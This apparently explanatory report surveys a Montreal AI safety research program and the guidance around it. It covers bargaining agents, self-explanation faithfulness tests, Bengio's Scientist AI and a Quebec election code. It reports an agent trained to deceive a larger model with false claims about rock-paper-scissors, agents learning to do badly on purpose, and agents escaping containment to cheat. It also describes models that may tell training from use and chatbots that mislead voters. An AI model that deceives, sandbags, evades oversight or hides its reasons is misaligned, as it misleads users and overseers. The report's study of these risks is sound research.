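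In one of these games, Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins in each round. Each agent has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each agent sends one message and then says how many coins it wants. If both demand all ten, they get five each, so one scores 50 points and the other 5, an average of 27.5. If they are honest and the agent with the winning hand takes all the coins, the average is 50. The winning hand changes from round to round, so both agents gain over time from honesty.

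The researchers compared three ways of training Qwen2.5, a model with about 7 billion parameters, and ran each one eight times. Some agents learned from their own reward, some from the two agents' combined reward and some through advantage alignment.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's points per round | Partner's points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Combined reward | Combined reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
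| Combined reward | Own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage alignment | Advantage alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage alignment | Own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage alignment | Combined reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Generous agents, trained on the combined reward, get almost perfect results with each other but do worse against a greedy agent than if they had been greedy too. Agents trained with advantage alignment gave up some of the gains from cooperation but lost little to greedy partners. They also took advantage of generous ones, earning 44.9 points to their partners' 37.1. A company might accept this in an agent that negotiates for it, but it falls short of the safety cluster's aim of "prosocial" behavior.

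The method failed in two of the eight runs of this game, where the agents ended up as greedy as those trained on their own reward. If those two runs earned 27.5 points each, the other six must have averaged about 46 out of a possible 50 to produce the overall average of 41.6. A developer could test the finished agents and discard the greedy ones, but each run takes about 48 hours on one high-end chip.

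Piche and colleagues then trained new agents against opponents that could no longer learn. After about 50 training steps, a Qwen2.5 agent began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and gave up coins. GPT-5 nano was also vulnerable in the one run that tested it. When the opponent was an agent trained with advantage alignment, the new agent learned to cooperate because it could not earn more by cheating.

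Without training, a model told to play tit-for-tat did so in the prisoner's dilemma but failed to cooperate reliably in the bargaining games. In training, agents become greedy if β is too small and can learn to do badly on purpose if it is too large, because multiplying the two agents' negative advantages makes the added term positive. With the settings used for Qwen, all three training runs on another model, Olmo 3, broke down and produced garbled text. Better settings might have prevented this, but the successful results come from one model family.

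*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), a study from outside the program that appeared a month earlier, supports the basic idea. It used a different algorithm and reports that language-model agents can influence each other's learning through interaction alone. This influence led to cooperation in some games and exploitation in others. Publishing such methods therefore helps people who want to build manipulative agents as well as those who want cooperative ones.

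Of the three Montreal papers, the one by Piche and colleagues fits the program best. In October 2024, IVADO listed among the safety cluster's aims a study of whether opponent shaping could guide negotiating agents away from selfish results, and the paper tested almost exactly that. The work most likely belongs to the "Robust multi-agent learning" project, which Courville co-leads. But the paper has no acknowledgments, so its funding is unknown.

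### From test settings to deployed agents

The arithmetic of the prisoner's dilemma applies to any agent that learns from its own rewards. The results for particular models are less likely to hold for newer models. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 nano were both set to low reasoning effort when they lost, and a late-2026 model that reasoned for longer might well notice a false claim about scissors and rock. It is unclear whether a developer could still train a small agent to cheat a stronger one in subtler ways, but the same test could help answer that question.

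*SafeArena* measures how often agents complete harmful tasks, but not how much harm deployed agents do, which also depends on how often people request such tasks. If a service handled a million tasks a day and one in 10,000 were malicious, agents with GPT-4o's completion rate of 22.8% would carry out about 23 harmful tasks a day. If one in 100 were malicious, they would carry out 2,280.

Even that rate could be higher or lower on real websites. Tur and colleagues gave the agents all the access they needed, while a real shop may limit what a new account can do and a real forum has moderators. But the automatic checks can miss harm that takes an unexpected form, such as when an agent rewords an abusive message and posts it on a different site.

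The bargaining experiments leave out other features of real markets. During training, though not afterward, advantage alignment requires information about how well the other agent is doing, which rival companies are unlikely to share. All the language-model games had only two players, so they can't show whether agents would collude at a third party's expense.

The agents also played ten rounds with the same partner, which gave them time to return favors and punish greed. Online, an agent may never meet the same partner again, or may not recognize it. If the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma is 40% instead of 90%, cooperating with a tit-for-tat player earns 5 points on average and defecting earns about 5.7, so a selfish agent would defect. A marketplace could make cooperation more likely by requiring agents to keep the same identity across deals.

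## Research on explanations, causal models and reasoning

A test like *SafeArena* shows what an agent did, but not why. If a system could give the true reasons for its decisions, people might catch a harmful goal before it caused harm. Members of the safety cluster have worked on explanations of this kind and on models of cause and effect, the two parts of IVADO's "reasoning" aim. They have tested explanations on language models with up to 70 billion parameters. Yoshua Bengio's goal-free "Scientist AI" is still mostly theory. The main papers on the two subjects list other funders, not IVADO or CFREF.

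### Testing whether an explanation is true

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the model's reasoning. An explanation can convince people without being faithful. For example, if a lending model rejects an applicant because of their postal code but gives low income as the reason, its explanation is plausible but unfaithful.

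Nobody can look up the true reason inside a large model and compare. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, therefore checked whether a model's explanations fit its own later behavior. Chandar and Reddy both belong to the safety cluster. One test in the paper went like this:

1. The researchers gave Llama 2, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, a news item about Microsoft's Hotmail email service. They asked whether it followed that Hotmail had raised its storage to 250 MB. The model answered yes.
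2. In a new session, they asked for the most important words, without which nobody could tell. The model listed eight words and phrases: Microsoft, Hotmail, storage capacity, 250MB, rivals, Google, Yahoo and Lycos.
3. They replaced these in the news item with a marker for removed text.
4. In a third session, they repeated the original question, with "unknown" as one of the permitted answers. The model answered "unknown", so its explanation passed.

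If the model had still answered yes, the words it listed could not have been essential. Without separate sessions, a model might simply give an answer consistent with the earlier conversation.

A model's faithfulness score is the share of its explanations that pass the test, counting only usable explanations of correct answers. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 film reviews correctly but refuses to explain 20 of those classifications. If 660 of the remaining 880 explanations pass, its score is 75%.

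Madsen and colleagues also tested two other kinds of explanation. In one, the model blanked out the important words. In the other, it edited the text to reverse its answer. For example, Llama 2 rejected a biology graduate for a senior software job, then changed the degree to computer science when the researchers asked for a small edit that would produce a yes. That explanation passed because the edited résumé got a yes in a new session.

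The study covered five models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It tested them on 25,000 film reviews, 1,600 multiple-choice questions and 277 pairs of texts and statements. No model was faithful throughout. The largest Llama 2 could edit film reviews to reverse its answer, but not the other texts. It could list the decisive words for the paired texts and for one of the two sets of multiple-choice questions, but not for film reviews. Mistral, a tenth of its size, was the best at listing the decisive words in reviews. Rewording the request made little difference to the largest Llama 2, so poor phrasing probably doesn't explain its failures.

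Madsen and colleagues conclude that people should not generally trust a model's account of itself. The evidence supports this, because users can't know which tasks a model explains well. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence doesn't show that models are incapable of explaining themselves, since a different request might work.

A pass is also weaker evidence than it looks. The Hotmail list passed because it contained the words that mattered to the question about storage, but it also included Google, Yahoo and Lycos, which were irrelevant. When the researchers asked Llama 2 to turn a scathing review of a film about Ned Kelly into a positive one with as few edits as possible, it rewrote almost everything. The rewrite also passed, although it reveals little about which words had mattered. In another version of the Hotmail test, the model gave the blanks as one reason for answering "unknown".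 Blanking out the same number of random words would show whether gaps alone were enough to change the answer, and restoring the listed words one at a time would show which were necessary.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard by treating a test that hides words as valid only if the model saw text with hidden words during training. Otherwise the model may be reacting to strange input. Madsen and colleagues had partly addressed this concern by finding that results were similar when the model blanked out the words itself, but the model still had to read a text full of gaps.

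The five models are old by late 2026, but the method still works on newer ones because it requires only sending questions and reading answers. The researchers left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 partly because OpenAI kept changing them, which would have made the results impossible to reproduce. They also feared the license terms would make them liable for damages if they published unflattering findings.

The paper's acknowledgments list CIFAR chairs, a Canada Research Chair, grants from the federal science council and computing time from a national provider, but not IVADO, R³AI or CFREF. The paper came out in January 2024, two months before IVADO named the cluster leaders, so the safety cluster took up a subject its members were already studying with other funding.

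### Training models to give truer reasons

Madsen and colleagues suggested that developers might train models to explain themselves more faithfully, but nobody has a set of true explanations to train on. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a substitute, "pseudo-faithful" explanations built around words that a separate method had identified as influential. A model trained on these can explain itself only as accurately as that method identifies influential words.

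*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a reward for faithful explanations. The researchers change one factor in a question, then check whether the model's decision changes and whether its explanation mentions that factor. The model gets 1 point if the explanation mentions a factor that changed the decision or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose changing the postal code reverses 40 of a lender's 100 decisions. The model mentions the postal code in 30 of those 40 cases and in 15 of the other 60. It is right in 75 cases (30 + 45), so its average reward is 0.75. A model that always mentioned the postal code would average only 0.40, so the reward discourages listing every possible reason. But if the postal code reversed only 2 decisions in 100, a model that never mentioned it would score 0.98 while missing both cases of discrimination. Rare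 causes can matter most for safety, so training data would need to include enough of them.

Researchers can check more when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. A study listed on researcher Austin Kraft's Mila profile examined DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that shows users its whole chain of reasoning, and found that it had a "sweet spot" of reasoning. A visible chain isn't necessarily faithful. Madsen and colleagues describe an earlier test in which Tamera Lanham and others put a false step, such as "2 + 3 = 6", into a model's chain and checked whether the answer changed to match. Faithfulness again depended on the model and the task. The test has its own flaw, because a model might treat the false step as a typo and ignore it.

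### The language cluster: sources and confidence

The language cluster also has a theme on interpretability and safety. According to IVADO's *Natural Language Processing*, six researchers are working to make machine learning models easier to interpret and trust. Three of them, Chandar, Aaron Courville and Christopher Pal, are also in the safety cluster.

A related project aims to move some of a language model's knowledge into an external store. A model normally stores what it learns in billions of numbers, where it is hard to find or correct a single fact. If it looks facts up instead, a person can read and fix the entries. The cluster hopes this will also reduce made-up answers. But a citation can also be unfaithful, because a model might retrieve a document and then answer from memory. Researchers could test for this by changing a fact in the document and seeing whether the answer changes.

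Reddy and Sreenath Madathil of McGill have a project on how language models that support decisions should communicate risk. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the predictions it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. A doctor can use a calibrated estimate without understanding how the model reached it. Calibration makes a model more useful as well as safer, so it falls in the disputed area between safety and capability research. IVADO describes the aims of these projects but no results.

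### Statistical guarantees

Pascal Germain of Université Laval leads the safety cluster's project on statistical guarantees for interpretable reasoning. Such a guarantee limits how often a system is likely to fail. Suppose researchers test 300 randomly chosen explanations and all of them pass. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

The researchers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero. A rate of 1% would be far too high for a system that makes a million decisions a day.

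The calculation is harder if researchers want to use the same data for training and testing, because the model may have memorized the answers. PAC-Bayes theory, which Germain has long worked on, corrects for this. In one version, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √[(K + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n]

where n is the number of examples and K measures how far training has moved from choices made before anyone saw the data. With 10,000 examples, δ of 0.05 and K of 50, the correction is about 5 percentage points. If K is 5,000, it is about 50 points and the guarantee is worthless. This is a serious obstacle for large models, which can change a great deal in training.

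Neither guarantee holds for out-of-distribution cases or against an attacker who picks the cases on purpose.

### Why keep several causal explanations

A cautious system should also consider several causal explanations, just as the office agent considers two rules about deleting files. Suppose a hospital's records show that patients who take a certain drug often have kidney failure, and an agent proposes giving the drug to everyone on a ward. Three causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, could explain the records. Each has a score that combines how well it fits the data with how plausible it was beforehand.

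| Causal graph | Score | Probability | Risk of serious harm from the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| An infection leads to both the prescription and the kidney failure | 6 | 60% | 0.1% |
| Kidney failure leads doctors to prescribe the drug | 3 | 30% | 0.1% |
| The drug causes kidney failure | 1 | 10% | 20% |

A system that keeps only the best graph puts the risk at 0.1%. A system that keeps all three gets

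0.6 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2.1%

If the hospital blocks any action with a risk above 1%, only the second system stops the agent. Nearly all of the risk comes from the least likely explanation.

With three graphs, anyone can do this by hand. With ten variables there are about 4 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs, even without loops. A GFlowNet is a neural network that learns to draw samples from such a huge set, so that it produces each object x with probability

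P(x) = R(x) / (sum of all scores)

where R(x) is the score of x. It builds each graph in steps. In the hospital example, it might first decide whether the drug and kidney failure have a direct link. "No" leads to the graph with a score of 6, and "yes" leads to the other two, whose scores add up to 4, so it should choose "no" 60% of the time. After a "yes", it should choose the second graph over the third 75% of the time. The third graph then comes up in 0.4 × 0.25, or 10%, of samples, as it should.

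The name comes from treating the scores as water flowing through pipes. For example, if ten units enter at the start, six might go one way and four the other, and the four might then divide into three and one. Training adjusts the network until the flow into every unfinished graph equals the flow out, and the flow into every finished graph equals its score.

Sampling can still miss an unlikely danger. The chance of never drawing the third graph in 20 samples is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A system needs 299 samples to have a 95% chance of drawing an explanation with a probability of 1% at least once. An imperfectly trained network might never produce it. In its 2024 slides, IVADO left open whether the method would scale. Bengio co-leads two of the safety cluster's projects that continue this work.

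### Bengio's proposal for a Scientist AI

Bengio wants to base a different kind of AI, called Scientist AI, on probabilities over explanations. He and twelve colleagues described it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, published two months before his Berkeley lecture of the same name. Scientist AI has a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. It could check the actions of AI agents, help scientists, and assist research on how to build more powerful systems safely.

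Companies today train chatbots first on human text and then on people's preferences. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that both steps can create goals that nobody chose. Imitating this text may copy human drives such as self-preservation, and rewards for approval teach the model to influence people. In a September 2026 blog post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio cited recent incidents in which agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks.

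Bengio and colleagues would change the training data first. If someone writes online that a vaccine is dangerous, the data would record only that this person said so. The system would treat the claim's truth as one possible reason the person made it. When a user asked about the vaccine, the system would estimate whether it is dangerous, not what people tend to say about it.

They would also make sure that training never rewards an answer for its consequences. Suppose a system predicts that a bank will fail, and the bank fails because the prediction makes customers panic. If developers kept the versions with the best record after release, they might favor versions whose predictions cause the predicted events. Under the proposal, each training run uses a fixed set of data, so causing a bank to fail would not earn a version any reward. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*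 (2026), a summary by the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop the idea, describes such a system as having no stake in the outcomes of its predictions.

### How far the safety proof goes

The 2026 paper contains a theorem about the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm too much even with a safety check in place. In simplified form,

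chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, the researchers group all possible predictors by how well they do on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

The proof is a few lines long and correct, but what it guarantees depends on C and R, which Bengio and colleagues say nobody can directly compute in practice. They argue that C should be small because training doesn't reward causing harm, and that R should be small because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. In their example, a system checks the replies of a mental health chatbot, and serious harm requires it to miss 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and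 the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the intuition does, and errors may not be independent. A neural network applies what it has learned to many cases, so if it learned something false, such as that isolation is good for anxious people, it could make thousands of matching errors. If one predictor in 1,000 in some group had learned this, R would be at least one in 1,000. Bengio and colleagues respond to this kind of concern that broad errors usually make a predictor do worse on the training objective, which moves it to a different group. That helps only if such predictors are rare there too, because R is the largest share in any group.

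They also suggest a way to test their claim that R is small. Researchers could train many predictors, search among those with similar training results and count how many are dangerous. Finding many would refute the claim, though finding none would not confirm it.

### Objections about cost, competition and hidden knowledge

Nobody can calculate exact probabilities over every possible explanation, but Bengio and colleagues argue that a neural network can estimate them quickly and sample explanations when a question needs more thought. It can also decline to answer if it is too uncertain. They expect more computing power to bring the system closer to the correct probabilities, making it both more accurate and safer.

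Sampling explanations could still take a lot of computation. Suppose a system samples 300 explanations before it approves an agent's action, and each sample takes as much computation as the action. Checking every action this way would multiply the agent's total computation by 301. If a quick check that takes as much computation as one action could pick out the riskiest 1% for full examination, the total would be only five times the original. That might be acceptable in a hospital or a power plant, but the quick check would have to be good at identifying dangerous actions.

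A system that only answers questions may also lose out to agents that do the work. The 2025 proposal addresses this concern well for science, where researchers can ask the system which experiment would tell them most and then run it themselves. Companies that want an agent to write software or book travel could keep the agent and use a Scientist AI to check it. *AI and World Models* (2026) offers some outside support by arguing that this type of model fits what is known about animal and human cognition. This is a reason to think the model could work well, but it doesn't show that the model would be safe.

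For tasks that need action, Bengio and colleagues would add separate code that people can inspect. This makes the predictor part of an agent, which the theorem doesn't cover, so the safety argument is least complete for the version most likely to compete with commercial agents. LawZero says it is now researching such extensions.

Small risks can also add up. The proposed check withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by more than a set limit. Suppose the limit is 0.5, the initial risk is 0.1% and each of 100 answers raises the log-odds by 0.1. Every answer would pass the check, but if the effects accumulated, the risk would rise to about 96%. Bengio and colleagues recognize the problem and suggest an overall risk budget, which they leave to future work.

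Finally, the predictor might contain information that never appears in its stated reasons, which is again the problem of unfaithful explanations. Bengio and colleagues want the stated reasons to contribute to the prediction, so that training penalizes reasons that don't support it. They acknowledge that this only partly solves the problem, because a network may contain knowledge that can't be expressed in words. Madsen and colleagues' approach would also help here, since researchers could remove a stated reason and see whether the prediction changed.

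The argument also does not cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes. Even a perfectly honest system can overlook a danger if the training data contain no sign of it.

### What exists so far and who pays for it

Researchers have applied parts of this work to language models. Tristan Deleu, Bengio and others applied GFlowNets to causal graphs in 2022, before R³AI won its grant. In a 2024 paper, Edward Hu, Bengio and others used GFlowNets to train language models to sample their reasoning. The Scientist AI is at an earlier stage. The 2026 paper sets requirements for converting the training data but doesn't provide a finished method, and it lists testing the assumptions as future work.

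LawZero has also run experiments on existing models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one of several sentences, then asked which sentence it had been reading at the time. The models often answered with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use one of these disturbances in training, so a model might be able to tell training from ordinary use and behave differently. This is a reason to worry about today's models, but it isn't evidence that a Scientist AI would work.

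The proposal's main source of money is LawZero and its backers, not R³AI. The 2026 paper's acknowledgements list the Gates Foundation, Schmidt Futures, the Future of Life Institute, CIFAR, Mila, the federal science council and several others, but not IVADO or CFREF. LawZero began in June 2025 with US$30 million from donors, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*. (Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* gives $40 million, presumably in Canadian dollars.) LawZero (2025) announced the Gates grant that August. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA for training and testing core components at scale.

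The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation. The two countries have since promised LawZero up to US$300 million, according to the headline of PR Newswire's *LawZero 获加拿大与德国最高 3 亿美元联合资助承诺*. Even if that figure is really in Canadian dollars, the maximum is more than twice the entire R³AI grant and about 100 times the safety cluster's estimated share. R³AI may be funding related methods through Bengio's two projects in the cluster, but it would be wrong to count the Scientist AI as a product of the program.

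## Ethics and governance research and the guidance drawn from it

Most of the program's work on "responsible" AI is done in the governance and ethics clusters. Judging by the titles, only two of their 26 projects are clearly about how an AI model might fail or misbehave. Most of the others concern organizations that adopt AI or people affected by it. The guidance that IVADO promoted in 2026 has a similar focus. None of it is binding, and very little concerns the companies that build the most powerful models.

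### The governance cluster

According to IVADO, the cluster's leaders in October 2024 were Foutse Khomh, Lyse Langlois and Pierre-Majorique Léger of HEC Montréal. The cluster aims to overcome what IVADO calls "the traditional opposition between innovation and regulation". Its governance axis covers legal, ethical and democratic questions about AI systems, from ordinary ones to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. This axis includes both safety and the promotion of innovation. The implementation axis covers the skills and tools that organizations need to use AI well. IVADO's concerns here include workers losing skills and autonomy, employers monitoring staff in minute detail, and people trusting AI tools too much.

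Six of the cluster's 14 projects deal wholly or partly with governance. Pierre Larouche of Université de Montréal is working with Khomh and Dalia Gesualdi-Fecteau on a "toolbox" for experiments in AI governance. He is also working with AJung Moon of McGill on gaps in Canada's governance of "embodied" AI, such as robots. Vincent Denault of Université de Montréal is studying whether AI lie detectors reinforce prejudice and weaken human agency.

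Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta has the project closest to AI safety in the strict sense, on measuring the risk of rare events in language models. Ordinary testing almost never finds rare failures. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1% of conversations about drug overdoses, and one conversation in 10,000 is about overdoses. If it never fails otherwise, its overall failure rate is

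1/100 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 1,000,000

A researcher who tested 2,000 random conversations would expect 0.2 of them to be about overdoses, and would almost certainly find no failures. Testing 2,000 conversations about overdoses would produce about 20 failures. The researcher could then multiply this 1% failure rate by 1/10,000, the share of conversations that are about overdoses, to estimate the overall rate. But this works only if the researcher knows which topics cause failures. If the chatbot also failed in one of every 100,000 ordinary conversations, the true rate would be about 11 times the estimate.

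The implementation projects include a framework for judging how ready health organizations are for AI, a study of machine translation in journalism, and a study of the psychology of people forced to use language models. Léger and three colleagues are studying how professionals who work with AI can stay aware of what is happening. This also matters for safety, because someone who has lost track of a situation can't easily take over when the system fails.

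Vera Bekes of McGill and Nizar Bouguila of Concordia University are evaluating whether transparency can reduce over-trust in AI among vulnerable people. The result could depend heavily on what they measure, because a warning that reduces over-trust could also lead people to make more mistakes overall, and a researcher who measured only over-trust would count it as a success. Suppose an AI tool gives 100 pieces of advice, 80 of them right, and people follow 76 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones. After a warning, they follow 60 right ones and 10 wrong ones. Over-trust has fallen, since they now follow half of the wrong advice instead of 90%, but they also reject 20 pieces of right advice instead of 4, so their total mistakes rise from 22 to 30.

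IVADO lists the researchers and titles for these projects but no methods or results. Judging by the titles, six of the 14 projects are on governance. The middle estimate of safety spending counts half of this cluster, which is roughly right if all research on AI governance counts as safety research. If only research on model failures counts, the share is one project in 14.

### The ethics cluster

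Joé T. Martineau of HEC Montréal, Annie Pullen Sansfaçon of Université de Montréal and Daniel Weinstock of McGill led the ethics cluster in October 2024. According to IVADO, the cluster aims for AI that respects human values and is attentive to marginalized communities. One of its three axes is about foreseeing where AI might lead society. Another is about power, including people's ability to understand AI and decide for themselves how it affects them. The third covers the theory of AI ethics and its use in practice.

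The cluster also follows new research and debates for the whole program, and it published 13 monthly newsletters between February 2025 and February 2026. Its other program-wide job is to develop ways to work with First Peoples and underrepresented groups. As part of this, it wants to rethink what counts as a result, since a journal article may be of little use to the community that helped produce it.

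Six of the seven projects the cluster presented in 2024 are still on its list, and it has added six more. Pullen Sansfaçon and Ulrich Aïvodji of ÉTS Montréal are working on protective optimization technologies, which people use to defend themselves against algorithms they don't control. For example, residents might coordinate their reports to a navigation app so that it stops sending traffic down their street. This doesn't require the company's cooperation, but it may move the traffic to the next street.

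Two of Martineau's projects, on the governance of autonomous organizations and on people's ethical skills in dealing with AI, are close to the subject of HEC Montréal's research chair in organizational ethics and AI governance. Jocelyn Maclure of McGill has a project on ethics training for computer scientists. Alexander Chung of Université Laval and two colleagues are using AI to reconnect Huron-Wendat myths and legends with the places they describe.

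Only one project, by Jean-Sébastien Dessureault of Université du Québec à Trois-Rivières, is explicitly about alignment. According to its title, it will use scenarios that put an AI system's ethics "under pressure", with explainable metrics. This is sensible, because a model may answer ethical questions well and still lie when it would otherwise fail at a task. Deciding which answers are right is harder, because in a dilemma that divides people, a low score might show only that the model disagrees with the researchers.

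| Main subject | Governance cluster | Ethics cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and governance | 4 | 1 |
| How models fail or misbehave | 1 | 1 |
| Workers, users and affected communities | 4 | 6 |
| Adoption by organizations | 5 | 0 |
| Ethics training, representation and disclosure | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 14 | 12 |

*Projects sorted by title. Some fit more than one row.*

The grants are small. The governance cluster's call offers a total of C$100,000 for up to four one-year projects, or C$25,000 each if it funds four. IVADO gave C$100,000 to Reihaneh Rabbany's exploratory project on AI manipulation. The ethics cluster's second call offers up to C$40,000 per project for one year, with no renewal. That could pay for a student and a set of interviews, but one year is too short to suit the cluster's aims. IVADO acknowledges that trust with First Peoples can take time to build, and a team with no existing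 relationships might spend most of the year establishing them.

### A code of conduct for political parties

IVADO's public guidance covers subjects related to these clusters' research, but only one of the four main texts it promoted in 2026, the code of conduct for political parties, has a named author on either cluster's list of researchers. Marc-Antoine Dilhac of Université de Montréal, who belongs to the ethics cluster, wrote the code with Christian Gagné and Catherine Régis, IVADO's director of social innovation and international policy.

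The code followed a project that IVADO began in spring 2024 with CEIMIA, a Montreal center for applied work on responsible AI. For the project's first report, IVADO and CEIMIA (2025) reviewed research on how AI affects elections and democracy. IVADO (2025) announced the code in October 2025, about a year before Quebec's general election.

Political parties that sign IVADO and CEIMIA's *Proposed Code of Conduct for the Use of AI by Québec* (2026) promise to get people's consent before using their personal information to target messages, and to give recipients the general reasons for the targeting. They also promise to disclose any foreign AI providers they use for political advertising, and not to deceive voters with AI or create fake social media accounts to spread their messages. A party with a chatbot must direct users to official election information.

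The promise on labels covers only AI-generated messages that no human has reviewed or approved, so a party can leave the label off an AI-made video if a staff member has approved it. The party must still use a watermark or similar marker, but the marker is meant to confirm where the video came from. The promise on deepfakes covers only those made "with intent to mislead voters", which allows satire but makes a breach hard to prove.

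Signing is voluntary, and the code contains no penalties. The parties only propose a monitoring group, which would consider how to put the principles into practice and whether to change Quebec's laws.

IVADO's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports that Quebec's National Assembly voted unanimously on March 24, 2026 to call on the parties represented there to adhere to the code "without delay". Five months later, and six weeks before the October 5 election, IVADO (2026) announced that four of them had endorsed it: the Coalition avenir Québec, the Quebec Liberal Party, the Parti Québécois and Québec solidaire. IVADO and CEIMIA also offered training to party staff.

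The signatories seem to have understood the code differently. The Coalition avenir Québec's director said the party had committed not to use AI in the campaign. Québec solidaire's spokesperson said all the parties had agreed not to use AI for electoral purposes. The code contains no such ban, and the Liberal leader spoke of fully embracing AI's opportunities.

The Conservative Party of Quebec was not among the four. Three days before the vote, its leader, Éric Duhaime, told reporters that AI had helped to structure the ideas in his latest book, according to The Canadian Press' *Conservative leader admits to using AI to write book* (2026). Guay (2026) reported in *Quebec Conservative leader acknowledges AI use in book and campaign materials* that the party's campaign had used AI too. Neither use would necessarily have broken the code, which allows parties to use AI for material that a person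 has reviewed.

After the election, Agence Science-Presse's *L’IA et les élections* (2026) concluded that AI-generated content did not have the feared effect. This is weak evidence that the code worked, because the article reached the same conclusion about other recent elections, where Quebec's code didn't apply. White (2026), in *L’IA dans la campagne électorale au Québec; La retraite pour François Gagnon*, listed an article from The Conversation Canada whose headline attributes the use of AI in the campaign more to citizens than to politicians. If that is right, the parties may have behaved well, but a code for parties did not cover most of the people making such content.

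Voters also consult chatbots that no party controls. Agence Science-Presse cites an estimate from McGill's Media Ecosystem Observatory that one Quebecer in five used AI during the campaign to compare parties and candidates. In a survey described in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *The Information Environment on the Eve of the 2026 Quebec Election*, 57% of people who used chatbots for political information had at least a fair amount of confidence in the chatbots' accuracy, compared with 15% of people who didn't. Yet 63% of Quebecers were very or extremely concerned that AI-generated content could manipulate the public.

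A policy brief from Mila gives some experimental evidence for that concern. It describes an online experiment during the 2025 federal election in which at least one voter in 13 changed their vote after a short conversation with a chatbot. The most persuasive chatbots were also more likely to mislead. If one voter in five used a chatbot and one in 13 of those changed their vote, about 1.5% of all voters would switch. This could decide a close race if all the changes favored the same party, but changes in opposite directions would cancel out. The effect may also be smaller in a real campaign, where voters also hear from friends, journalists and rival parties. The code offers little protection here because the parties can't make promises on behalf of the companies that run chatbots. They propose only a dialogue with the operators of online platforms.

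### Intimate images, public purchasing and company boards

The harm is more direct in a report on AI-made intimate images of people who did not consent to them. Daniela Rojas and Claudia Del Pozo of the Eon Institute wrote it at IVADO's request, with a contribution from their colleague Nicté Cabañas. They compared laws and policies in Canada and Mexico and interviewed nine experts from the two countries. According to IVADO's *Images intimes non consensuelles facilitées par l’IA* (2026), women appeared in 99% of the deepfake videos found online in 2023. (The figure presumably refers to sexual deepfakes.)

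The report's main finding is that laws alone don't protect people. Canada changed its law in June 2026 but was still considering rules for online platforms. In Mexico, enforcement of the *Ley Olimpia*, a set of reforms against digital sexual violence, varies from state to state, and only 0.5% of complaints about such images reach the courts. The figure doesn't show why the rest don't. Police may lack training, or the offender may be anonymous or abroad, and these problems need different solutions. Nine interviews can help identify such obstacles but can't show how common each is.

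Rojas and Del Pozo recommend specialized training for police and the courts, better support for survivors and faster removal of images. They also want Canada and Mexico to agree on minimum standards for platforms. Neither government has to follow this advice. IVADO published it on October 26, 2026, so it is too early to expect new rules.

On November 18, IVADO (2026) announced a guide to buying AI that contains 48 practices for reducing AI's environmental impact, including its use of energy, water and minerals. CIRAIG, a research center attached to Polytechnique Montréal and Université du Québec à Montréal, researched and wrote the guide for IVADO, CEIMIA and Future Earth Canada. The guide is mainly for purchasing staff in public bodies.

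The practices cover a purchase from start to finish. Staff first ask whether they need AI, then set up governance and consider the likely impacts before they write the specifications. Later they train users and publish figures on the system's performance. The guide recommends that organizations start with steps that achieve a lot for little effort.

Following the guide is optional, but a supplier would have to comply with any practice that an agency wrote into its contract. At least some Quebec government officials know the guide, because the government sat on the project's advisory committee. The guide's publishers held a webinar to present it, but changes to agencies' contracts will be a better measure of its influence than webinar attendance.

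The newest text, IVADO's *Gouvernance de l’IA en entreprise* (December 3, 2026), advises company boards. The consortium warns that employees at many Canadian companies are adopting AI faster than directors can understand its risks. It recommends that boards learn more about AI and modernize their risk management, and that governments give companies clear policy guidance.

Figures on the TSX 60, an index of large companies on the Toronto Stock Exchange, support the warning. The share of these companies that identified AI as a major risk rose from 75% in 2025 to 93% in 2026, or from about 45 companies to 56. The share that reported direct board oversight of AI rose from 58% to 87%. However, few companies explained what they were doing about the risks, and a company can report oversight without supervising its AI systems well.

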